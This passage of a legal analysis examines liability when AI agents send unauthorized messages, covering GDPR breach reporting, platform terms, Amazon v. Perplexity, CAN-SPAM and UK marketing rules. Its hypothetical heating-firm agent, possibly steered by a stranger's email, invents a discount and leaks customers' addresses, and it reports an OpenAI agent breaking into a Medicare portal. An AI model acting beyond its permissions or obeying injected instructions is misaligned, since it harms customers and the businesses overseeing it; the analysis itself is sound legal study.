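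The firm would therefore probably still be liable in negligence for letting an agent that reads strangers' emails write to the whole customer list. A limit of 20 emails an hour would have helped no matter who caused the offer. Requiring an employee's approval is also sensible, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire warn that an attacker may be able to control what that employee sees. A firm that took both precautions but still suffered an unusually skillful attack would have a good defense.

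Supporters of shared responsibility would look at what the developer and vendor did to stop outsiders from steering the agent. The model may follow a stranger's instructions too readily, or the vendor's product may fail to check who is writing. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf* that a chatbot immune to prompt injection can still be misused if it does not verify who is asking it to act. A missing identity check would usually be the vendor's fault. The firm would be more to blame if it had given an agent handling deliveries the whole customer list against the vendor's advice.

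To recover anything from the vendor, the firm would need the stranger's original email and a record of how the agent responded to it, because without them it could not show that an outsider was involved. Even with them, its contract would cap what it could recover at £3,000 unless a court found the cap unreasonable. The firm has separate duties to protect the personal data in the spreadsheet, whoever caused the agent to send it.

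## When a wrongly sent message is a data breach, and who must report it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is Europe's main law on personal data. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, with nearly the same rules on data breaches. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure or access.

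The heating firm's emails fit this definition because they disclosed customers' names and home addresses, which are personal data, to people who had no right to see them. If the spreadsheet lists the same 400 customers who received it, the firm sent each customer's address to the other 399.

The firm's only real argument would be that there was no "breach of security", because nobody broke in and the firm itself had given the agent the customer list and a mail account. That argument is weak because Article 32 requires businesses to protect data against accidents as well as attacks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators issue joint guidance, treats an email with the wrong attachment as a breach even when an honest employee sent it. The definition does not depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake, or on whether an outsider was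 directing the program.

Some wrongful disclosures are not security failures, though. If the firm's manager decides to sell the customer list to a window company and tells the agent to send it, the sale may well be unlawful, but the rules on reporting breaches do not fit it well because the data went where the firm intended. The spreadsheet is different because nobody at the firm wanted the customers to have it.

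A wrong message that discloses no personal data is not a personal data breach. If the agent had sent the 40% offer without the spreadsheet, the firm would have had nothing to report. The start-up that emailed Zoho about a rival bid disclosed a company's secret, so it probably had no personal data breach either, unless the email contained details about people at the rival. The agent's false claim that a local plumber had lost his license breaks a separate GDPR rule, which requires personal data to be accurate, but it is not a security failure. But if the agent had changed 400 customer records to show a price of £540, that would be an accidental alteration of personal data, and the firm would have to treat it as a breach even if it had sent no emails.

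### Telling the regulator and the customers

Under Article 33, the firm must notify the regulator, which in the UK is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The notice covers what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences, what the firm has done in response, and whom the regulator can contact. A firm that does not yet know all this can send the missing details later. In the UK, failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

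Article 34 requires the firm to tell the affected people as well, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The firm does not have to tell them if encryption made the data unreadable to the recipient, or if the firm has since acted to remove the high risk. It can make a public announcement instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

The firm must keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. The record must cover the facts of the breach, its effects and what the firm did about it. The agent's logs can supply much of this information if somebody saves them before the vendor's system deletes them.

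Two examples from guidance that the EDPB adopted in 2021 help show when a misdirected email is serious enough to report. In the first, the organizer of a language course means to send a list of 15 participants to a hotel, but sends it to 15 former participants. The list contains names, email addresses and food preferences, and reveals that two people are lactose intolerant. The organizer notices immediately and asks the recipients to delete it. The EDPB thinks an internal record is enough. In the second, a public employment office emails jobseekers about training courses and accidentally attaches a file with the names, addresses and social security numbers of more than 60,000 people. The office must notify both the regulator and the jobseekers.

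The heating firm's spreadsheet falls between these examples. It contains no social security numbers, but it reveals home addresses to 400 people the firm barely knows. One customer might be hiding from a violent former partner. A dishonest recipient might visit the others, pretending to be the firm's engineer. The firm would struggle to show that a risk is unlikely, so it should notify the ICO.

It is less clear whether the firm must also tell the customers, because the risk to most of them is not high. The answer would change if the spreadsheet included the codes for key boxes outside elderly customers' homes. The firm will be writing to all 400 anyway to withdraw the offer and ask them to delete the file, so it has little reason not to explain what happened.

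### The first 72 hours

Suppose the agent sends the emails in the early hours of a Friday.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 1:00 a.m. | The agent sends the 400 emails. | The breach happens, but nobody knows about it. |
| 2:10 a.m. | A customer replies that she can see everyone's address. The agent thanks her and files her message. | The 72 hours may have started. |
| 9:00 a.m. | Staff open the inbox and find the acceptances and her reply. | The firm must investigate. |
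| 9:20 a.m. | The manager opens the spreadsheet and confirms the mistake. | The firm is certainly aware, and the 72 hours have started. |
| 9:40 a.m. | Staff disconnect the agent, save its logs and write to all 400 customers. | This reduces the harm and starts the record. |
| 4:00 p.m. | The firm sends the ICO a first report. | It meets the deadline and can add details later. |
| Monday, 2:10 a.m. | 72 hours have passed since the customer's reply. | This is the earliest likely deadline. |
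| Monday, 9:20 a.m. | 72 hours have passed since the manager's check. | This is the latest likely deadline. |

In the UK, the 72 hours include weekends, so a firm that waits until Monday to take advice may already have missed the deadline.

Under the EDPB's guidance, a business is aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. It can investigate briefly before the reporting deadline starts to run. But if someone outside the business reports receiving another person's data and provides evidence, the EDPB considers the business aware from then on. The customer's reply at 2:10 a.m. was evidence of that kind, although only the software had processed it.

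The guidance does not deal with a complaint that only software has handled. The closest precedent is probably the Irish regulator's 2020 decision on Twitter, where a flaw had made some users' private tweets public. Staff at Twitter's American company recognized a possible data breach on 3 January 2019. They did not follow their own procedure, and the data protection officer of the Irish company, which was legally responsible for the data, heard about it only on 7 January. The Irish company notified the regulator the next day. The regulator found that the company should have been aware of the breach by 3 January, and fined it €450,000 for late notification and poor records.

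By the same reasoning, a business cannot delay the deadline by giving its inbox to software that fails to pass complaints on. If the heating firm's agent had filed the customer's message where nobody looked until Tuesday, the firm would have a poor excuse for reporting late. But a small firm with no night staff can reasonably argue that even with a good procedure, nobody would have known until 9 a.m. The agent's 1 a.m. log entry should not count as awareness, because it shows only that an attachment was sent, not that sending it was a mistake. An automatic alert about 400 outgoing spreadsheets is more like the customer's complaint, since the firm set up the alert to learn of such things.

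### Controller and processor

The duty to notify the regulator falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The heating firm is the controller for its customer emails. The vendor that runs the agent is a processor, because it handles the data on the firm's behalf.

A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. It does not have to assess the risk first or notify the regulator itself. If the vendor's engineers notice the mass mailing at 1:30 a.m., they should tell the firm straight away, without waiting to find the cause. The EDPB generally treats the controller as aware once the processor has told it, so a slow vendor can push back the firm's deadline while customers remain exposed. The contract can prevent this by giving the vendor a fixed period to report, such as 12 hours.

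The developer's role depends on where the model runs. If the vendor sends each customer's email to the developer's servers for the model to answer, the developer usually becomes a further processor and must report breaches to the vendor. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the developer never handles the customers' data, so it has no role under these rules.

If the vendor, as a processor, decides to use the data for its own purposes, it counts as the controller for that use under Article 28(10). Suppose it copies the heating firm's emails to train a new product, and the product later reveals a customer's address to a stranger. The vendor would have to notify the regulator itself, and it would need its own lawful basis for the training. The firm might also have to explain why it let the vendor have the data on those terms.

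*ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, sets out the ICO's early thinking about AI agents. The ICO considers organizations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop and use, and it lists the difficulty of assigning controller and processor roles among several suppliers as a risk. These roles are harder to assign with an agent than with ordinary software, because an agent may send data to a tool or another company's agent that nobody chose in advance. A firm that cannot list where its agent sends data will not know which companies must report a breach to the firm.

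### Employees who ignored their instructions

Courts sometimes show sympathy to employers whose staff disobeyed them, but the EU's Court of Justice has shown little in data protection cases, so a business whose agent disobeyed it may get little too. In *juris* (C-741/21), a lawyer told a German legal database company in 2018 to stop using his data for marketing, but it kept sending him advertising leaflets. When he sued for compensation, the company argued that it had a system for handling such objections and that an employee might have failed to follow instructions.

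Under Article 82, a controller that has broken the GDPR must pay for the resulting damage unless it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused it. The Court held in April 2024 that a controller cannot meet this test merely by blaming a person who acted under its authority. The controller must make sure that its staff follow its instructions. The lawyer still had to prove that he had suffered actual damage, however small.

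The ruling concerns people acting under a business's authority, not AI agents, but the Court's reasoning seems to apply at least as well to software. If a business cannot excuse itself by blaming an employee who made their own decision, it should hardly be able to do so by blaming a program it set up. UK courts can take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit took full effect.

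A mistake does not automatically make the business liable, though. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), staff at a German electronics shop gave one customer's appliance and credit documents to another customer who had jumped the queue. The staff got everything back within half an hour. The Court held in January 2024 that the mistake did not by itself prove that the shop's security measures were inadequate, but that the shop had to prove they were adequate. Compensation for poor security under the GDPR therefore resembles the care view, except that the burden of proof falls on the business. This removes one of the main difficulties a claimant faces in negligence.

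The heating firm would probably fail to prove that its measures were adequate, for the same reasons it would look careless in a negligence claim. Regulators' warnings make it harder to defend giving an agent so much access. In February 2026, for example, the Dutch data protection authority advised organizations not to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data.

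The sums may still be small. In *MediaMarktSaturn*, the Court did not accept a purely hypothetical fear of misuse as damage when the other customer had evidently never looked at the documents. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), where police officers' pension statements were posted to the wrong addresses, the English Court of Appeal likewise held that a fear of misuse must be well founded. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be suitable compensation for losing control of data that strangers had collected from Facebook. At that rate, 400 successful claims would cost €40,000.

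### The Lithuanian health centre

Fines follow a separate rule, which the Court of Justice explained in a case from Lithuania (C-683/21). The country's National Public Health Centre asked a company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The app went online in April 2020 and collected data from 3,802 people. The centre never bought it because it lacked funding, and argued that it was not the controller. The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000.

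In December 2023 the Court held that the centre could be a controller if it had helped decide the app's purposes and means, even though it had not handled any data or agreed to the app's release. It would not be a controller if it had expressly objected before the release. The heating firm is in a much weaker position because it deliberately used the agent to handle its customers' data. It remains the controller even though nobody at the firm approved the emails.

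The Court added that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The controller can be liable for what its processor does on its behalf, but not if the processor used the data for its own purposes or in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements.

The heating firm might rely on this last exception, since it had arranged for the vendor's agent to answer delivery questions and the agent did something else. That argument would be convincing if the vendor had ignored the firm's settings and connected the agent to the customer list without asking. It is much less convincing if the vendor did what it had promised and the software went wrong within the permissions the firm had given it, because no company departed from the arrangements and the firm's choice of permissions is likely to be the negligence. The exception concerns fines, so it would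 not excuse the firm from reporting the breach.

### Morrisons and the disloyal auditor

Employers have had more success in the UK Supreme Court. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), Morrisons had given its payroll data to Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor, to pass to its outside auditors. Skelton, who resented a disciplinary warning, kept a copy of the data, put the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online and sent them to newspapers. More than 9,000 of those colleagues sued Morrisons. The Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because Skelton had been pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business. It also held that data protection law does not rule out an employer's vicarious liability in other cases.

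This decision would probably not be much help to a business whose AI agent leaks data. Since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has ruled out vicarious liability for software, customers would instead claim that the business had broken its own duty to keep their data secure. Morrisons largely avoided liability on that ground too, because the trial judge found that its own shortcomings had not caused the leak. The heating firm could not argue the same, because its shortcomings did cause its leak.

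Even as an analogy, *Morrison* supports the customers' case more than the firm's. No grudge was involved here, and the heating firm's agent attached the spreadsheet while writing to customers, which was its job. If a clerk had done the same, the employer would usually have to pay compensation.

### OpenAI's email to Services Australia

In September 2026, the Australian government received one of the best-documented notices of an unauthorized act by an AI agent. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending on 19 June when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) describes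 the task as a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing earlier test runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for about 35 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

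The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's later public statement, which Gibson reproduces at length, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved but still reports no access to patient records. First reports often contain errors like this, which is a good reason to let organizations send them early and correct them later.

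OpenAI apologised for both the access and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timeliness and method of the disclosure "inadequate".

Australia's data breach law, however, probably did not require OpenAI to notify anyone. OAIC's *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (2024), about an earlier health data leak, explains that organizations covered by the Privacy Act 1988 must notify the people affected by certain breaches. They must also notify the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator. The duty applies when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. An organization that suspects such a breach has up to 30 days to assess it, and must then notify as soon as practicable. The duty falls on whoever held the information, which was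 Services Australia. OpenAI was the intruder, and it had found no sign that its model had reached any personal information.

Hall (2026), in *Comment*, argues that an incident like this might not have been reportable in the UK either, given the nature of the data. That seems right if the data were only aggregate statistics, because there would have been no personal data breach. Even if the data had included patient records, the GDPR would have placed the duty to report on the health agency. Article 33 does not require an intruder to warn the agency, because the intruder is not its processor, although the intruder may be the only one that knows about the breach.

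The same gap could affect an ordinary business. If the heating firm's agent used a leaked password to copy a competitor's mailing list, the competitor would have a breach to report but might never find out about it. The heating firm could see the copying in its own logs, but Article 33 would not require it to tell the competitor.

New rules on AI safety may fill part of this gap for the largest developers, but none would cover a heating firm's email agent. California's SB 53 gives these developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the definition is narrow and that no AI agent's escape has clearly met it so far. In Australia, the review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator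 after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the government then announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty of rapid notification, and that it is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law.

### California's narrower definition

Hall also objects that UK law lets the business decide whether to report, though it may have reasons to play down the risk. Hall prefers the American health privacy law HIPAA. When a breach affects more than 500 people, HIPAA requires notice to those people, the government and the media within 60 days. But HIPAA also leaves room for judgment, since an organization can avoid giving notice by showing a low probability that anyone compromised the data. Hall's concern is still fair, because a regulator rarely sees the breaches that a business decides not to report.

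California's general breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, leaves less to judgment but covers much less data. A business must notify California residents if an unauthorized person has acquired certain unencrypted information about them, even if harm is unlikely. The law covers a person's name combined with something more sensitive, such as a social security number, medical information, or a bank account number with the code needed to use it. It also covers an email address with its password. Since the start of 2026, businesses have had to notify residents within 30 days of discovering the breach. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them.

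A Californian heating firm that sent out the same spreadsheet would not have to notify anyone under this law, because names and home addresses alone do not trigger the duty. If the spreadsheet also showed which customers needed reliable heating because of a heart condition, the firm would probably have to notify those customers, but 400 customers would be too few to require a report to the attorney general. The British firm has to consider within three days whether to make its first report, even if the spreadsheet contains only names and addresses.

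### The Digital Omnibus

EU law may soon require fewer breach reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, a controller would have to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to put people at high risk, and it would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. It would report through a single EU portal that also takes reports under cybersecurity laws.

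The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its version would also extend deadlines and change which breaches businesses report, but no obligation had changed by early November, as Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The 72-hour rule applies until the EU adopts that text.

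The change would matter most for breaches like the spreadsheet. An Irish heating firm that sent the same list of names and addresses might decide that the risk was real but not high. It would then have to record the breach, but it would not have to tell the regulator or, under Article 34, the customers. Supporters can fairly argue that regulators receive too many reports of minor mistakes, and AI agents that send thousands of emails could add many more. But a regulator that receives reports of only the worst cases will find it harder to notice that the same vendor's agent has attached the wrong file at 50 different firms. The UK would keep its current rule unless Parliament changed it, so the British firm would still have to notify the ICO.

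## What platform terms and anti-spam laws add

Businesses send emails, WhatsApp messages and LinkedIn posts through other companies' services. To open an account, a business agrees to terms that usually make it responsible to the service provider for everything the account sends. If a message advertises something, anti-spam law also applies, and it already has rules for who is responsible when several companies help send one advertisement.

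### What account holders agree to

Amazon's *Conditions of Use*, last updated on 30 May 2025, require each customer to accept "responsibility for all activities that occur under your account or password". The clause has no exception for activities the customer did not want, so it covers an AI agent that ignores its instructions. LinkedIn's November 2025 user agreement makes members responsible for anything that happens through their accounts unless they close the account or report misuse. That exception would probably help a business whose account was taken over by a stranger more than one whose own agent misbehaved. Google's terms for Workspace, its paid email and office software, require a business to ensure that everyone using its accounts follows Google's rules.

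The services differ more on automation. LinkedIn bans bots and other unauthorized automated messaging, so a business that lets an AI agent write to strangers there may break its contract even if every message is accurate. WhatsApp lets businesses automate replies if customers can easily reach a person instead. A business needs the customer's permission to write first, and on WhatsApp's platform for larger businesses it must also use a template that WhatsApp has approved. The heating firm's agent could not have sent its invented offer as a first message on that platform unless the firm already had an approved template for discounts. Google bans unsolicited bulk advertising but does not approve emails in advance. A paid Workspace account can normally send 2,000 emails a day, so Google's limit would not have stopped the 400 emails.

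Amazon has the most detailed rules on disclosure. Its conditions for shoppers require an agent to identify itself in every request to Amazon's servers and to answer truthfully if anyone asks whether it is a computer. The agent must not imitate the speed of human typing or get around attempts to block it. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* also require agents used by businesses that sell on its site to identify themselves as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and stop if Amazon asks. One seller replied that "automated software" could cover ordinary programs that collect new orders and send back tracking numbers.

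These rules mainly protect the platform. An agent that identifies itself to Amazon's servers may still let a buyer believe that a person wrote to her, unless she asks.

A platform can enforce its terms much faster than a court can. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts and cancel orders "in its sole discretion". Google's Workspace terms have generally given a business 24 hours to correct a violation before suspension, but let Google act immediately in an emergency. If the heating firm's provider blocked its account at 8 a.m., the firm could not email its retraction at 9 a.m., and more customers might accept in the meantime. It would need another way to reach them, such as a text message or a notice on its website.

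### Why the recipient usually cannot rely on the terms

A business makes these promises to the platform, and the recipient of a message is not a party to that contract. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered such a term in its 2011 decision on the man who sold goods through his wife's eBay account. eBay's terms made members generally liable for all activity on their accounts, but the court held that the clause applied between the wife and eBay and gave the buyer no rights against her.

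An English court might reach a different result if everyone involved had accepted the same rules. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), two yacht owners entered a race under a club's rules, which required anyone who broke them to pay for the damage. One yacht sank the other, and the House of Lords held the owner at fault liable under the rules, even though each owner had dealt only with the club. A buyer and seller on the same marketplace are in a similar position, but they would still have to show that the clause on account activity was meant to protect other members as well as the platform. The heating firm's customers can't make this argument, because they use many different mail providers and never signed up with the firm's provider.

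The terms may still be useful evidence. A business that ignored its provider's ban on bulk mail will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

A contract between the business and the recipient, by contrast, can change what they owe each other. If Amazon lists one of its own products below the correct price, its conditions allow it to cancel the order or ask the customer what to do. The heating firm could put a similar clause in its service plans, though UK consumer law would let a court disregard it if it was unfair.

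### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop this and tried to block the Assistant. When that failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

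On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Chesney thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

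The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read that word to mean a person or an organization. It described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

That conclusion alone could not decide the case, because the Assistant might have been either Perplexity's tool or the user's. The court looked at how the software worked, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the user's browser. Perplexity's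 servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The CFAA's criminal penalties also influenced the court. American judges resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and the court worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary Comet users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

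An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), had the opposite outcome. Power ran a website that let people manage several social media accounts in one place, and it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Cooley notes that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

Many agents that send messages probably work more like Power's system than like Comet. They run on a vendor's servers, which connect directly to the business's mail or social media account. If a platform told the vendor to stop and the vendor continued, the *Perplexity* ruling might not protect the vendor.

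### What the ruling left open

The decision concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be "accessing" a website. Greater autonomy could also change the result. The court stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. If an agent chose to enter a site nobody had mentioned, it would be harder to say that the user intentionally entered it.

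The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to examine closely what each provider does to help its users. A provider that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" could become the legally relevant actor. Goldman expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs if that happens. His criticism seems fair, because two agents could send the same message for the same user, and the developer's liability might depend on whether the traffic passed through the user's laptop.

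The court also left contract and tort claims alone. In a footnote, it confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the rules on agents in those terms are addressed to people who use or deploy one, so Amazon may find it easier to enforce them against its customers than against Perplexity. To act against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the company itself had accepted the terms, or bring a tort claim such as interference with its customer contracts.

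On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider the ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted" (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that the servers did communicate directly, it will undermine the fact on which the ruling most depended.

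Constantin reports that Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse that weekend. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions the shoppers had accepted. Amazon based both moves on contract law, so it may not need the hacking statute to keep agents out.

The ruling gives the tool view some support because a federal appeals court called an AI agent a tool and attributed its actions to the user. But the court was interpreting the word "whoever" in one statute and expressly avoided creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A customer who wants a business to honor a discount its AI agent offered could cite the case only for its general approach.

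### CAN-SPAM

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is the main American law on email advertising. It allows commercial email without the recipient's consent, but each email must have accurate sender details, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. Many of these duties fall on whoever "initiates" the email, which means originating or transmitting it, or procuring someone else to do so. More than one person can initiate the same email.

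*Power Ventures* shows how broadly this definition can apply. Power offered its users a chance to earn $100 by recruiting friends. When a user agreed, Power created a Facebook event, and Facebook's system automatically emailed invitations to the user's friends. The Ninth Circuit held that the users, Power and Facebook had all initiated the emails. This helped Power, because it meant that Facebook's name in the sender line was accurate.

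To procure an email, a business must intentionally pay or induce "another person" to send it. An AI agent is not a person, so a business that uses one does not procure emails from it. The more natural reading is that the business originates the emails itself, and the definition of originating does not mention intention. A business may therefore be more directly responsible for its AI agent's emails than for emails sent by a marketing company it hired.

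The Act exempts "routine conveyance", which covers a mail provider that automatically passes on emails to addresses someone else chose. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a vendor whose agent wrote the email and picked the recipients from a customer list.

The FTC, state attorneys general and internet access providers can sue under the Act, but recipients cannot. The maximum civil penalty is more than $50,000 per email, but to obtain it the FTC must show that the business knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. The FTC can generally obtain an order to stop the conduct without proving what anyone knew.

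Another section makes a business liable for benefiting from emails with false sender information if it knew or should have known about them, expected to profit, and took no reasonable action to prevent or report them. An online shop that pays affiliates for each sale should therefore investigate if it hears that an affiliate's AI agent is inventing sender names.

### Phone calls, texts and the Dish Network ruling

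The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts telemarketing calls, and courts have generally treated text messages as calls. It does not cover email. Unlike CAN-SPAM, it lets recipients sue, for $500 per unlawful call or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial", so a business generally needs a person's consent before calling with one.

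In 2013 the FCC ruled on when a seller is liable for calls that another company makes on its behalf. Dish Network, a satellite television company, had asked whether it was responsible for calls by independent retailers who sold its service. The FCC decided that a company initiates a call by taking the steps needed to physically place it, so a seller does not usually initiate calls made by an outside telemarketer. But the seller can still be liable under ordinary agency law, including apparent authority and ratification.

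The ruling gave examples of evidence that would support apparent authority. The seller might let the telemarketer enter orders in its sales system, use its trademark, or see detailed information about its prices and customers. It might also approve the telemarketer's scripts, or know about unlawful calls and fail to stop them. A business already does several of these things when it connects an AI agent to its customer list and lets the agent use the company name.

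However, these rules concern outside companies, not software. A business that runs a calling agent on its own phone account places the calls itself. If a vendor runs the agent, the vendor may be the one that physically places the calls, and the business would be liable only through agency law, with the vendor as its legal agent.

The FCC's ruling carries less weight than it once did. In 2014 the FCC conceded before a federal appeals court in Washington that its list of examples did not bind any court. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a TCPA case, it held that the FCC's interpretation does not bind trial courts in private lawsuits. A judge must now decide what the Act means, giving the FCC's view only appropriate respect.

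The main conclusion still holds because it never depended only on the FCC. The Supreme Court has long assumed that when Congress creates a claim for damages, it intends to apply the ordinary rules on responsibility for others. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $61 million against Dish over an outside retailer's calls to people on the national Do Not Call registry. Dish's contract described the retailer as an independent contractor, but the jury could find that Dish had the power to control the retailer and had overlooked its violations. The Ninth Circuit's 2018 decision on AC Referral's text messages also relied on agency law.

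### Marketing emails in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, a business may neither "transmit, nor instigate the transmission of" unsolicited marketing emails to individuals without their consent. "Instigate" covers a company that gets somebody else to send its advertising. Both words apply whether or not a person wrote the email. The rule protects people, sole traders and some partnerships, but not companies, so an AI agent can send a limited company an advertisement that would need consent if it went to a private individual.

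An exception known as the soft opt-in lets a business email its existing customers without asking for consent. It applies if three conditions are met:

- The business obtained the customer's address while selling, or negotiating to sell, a product or service.
- The email advertises the business's own similar products or services.
- The customer had a simple way to refuse marketing when the business collected the address, and has one in every later email.

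The ICO, which enforces the regulations, judges an email by its content, not by what the business calls it. In 2021 it fined American Express £90,000 for sending more than four million marketing emails to customers who had opted out. The company had described them as service messages, but they encouraged customers to use their cards. A 2025 Act raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

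Anyone who suffers damage because of a breach can also claim compensation. The business has a defense if it proves that it took the care reasonably required to comply. It also bears the burden of proof when someone claims compensation for poor security under the GDPR.

The EU's rules are similar because the British regulations implemented the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive. In *Inteligo Media* (C-654/23), decided in November 2025, the Court of Justice considered a Romanian legal news site that emailed a daily newsletter to people with free accounts. The newsletter summarized new laws and linked to articles, some of which required payment. The Court held that the newsletter was direct marketing. It also held that the soft opt-in could apply even though the users had paid nothing, because the free account was a way to promote the paid service.

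Canada's anti-spam law is broader still, because it prohibits a business not only from sending commercial messages without consent but also from causing or permitting them to be sent. A business that leaves an agent running after seeing it send advertisements would struggle to deny that it permitted them. But a business is not liable if it proves that it exercised due diligence.

### Whether the heating firm's emails were marketing

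The 400 emails were marketing because they offered customers a discount to renew a paid plan. It makes no difference that the heating firm never planned a campaign and had set up its agent to answer questions about deliveries, which is not marketing. If the agent had correctly answered one customer's delivery question and added "renew now for 40% off", that sentence would probably have made the email marketing too.

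The firm could try to rely on the soft opt-in, because it got the addresses from people who bought the plan and the emails were about the same plan. It would still have to show that customers could refuse marketing when they signed up and in each email since. An agent built for delivery questions probably did not add an unsubscribe link. If it didn't, the firm broke the rule for all 400 customers. If 60 of them had already opted out of marketing, the emails to those 60 would have been unlawful even with a link.

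The firm is the obvious party to hold responsible under the British rule, because the emails went from its account to its own customers. It transmitted them even though it had forbidden the offer. If a stranger steered the agent, the stranger instigated the emails, but the firm may still have transmitted them. In that case, its defense to a compensation claim would depend on its precautions, and it had few. One unwanted email rarely causes measurable damage, though, and the ICO's fines have usually concerned many thousands of messages, so a warning seems more likely than a large fine.

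None of this changes what the firm owes under the offer, since a customer can accept a discount that arrived in an unlawful email.

If the 9 a.m. retraction only withdraws the offer and explains the spreadsheet, it is a service message, so the firm can send it to everyone, including customers who have opted out of marketing. If the firm adds a 10% discount as an apology, it is advertising again. It should send the discount offer separately, with an unsubscribe link, and leave out the customers who opted out.

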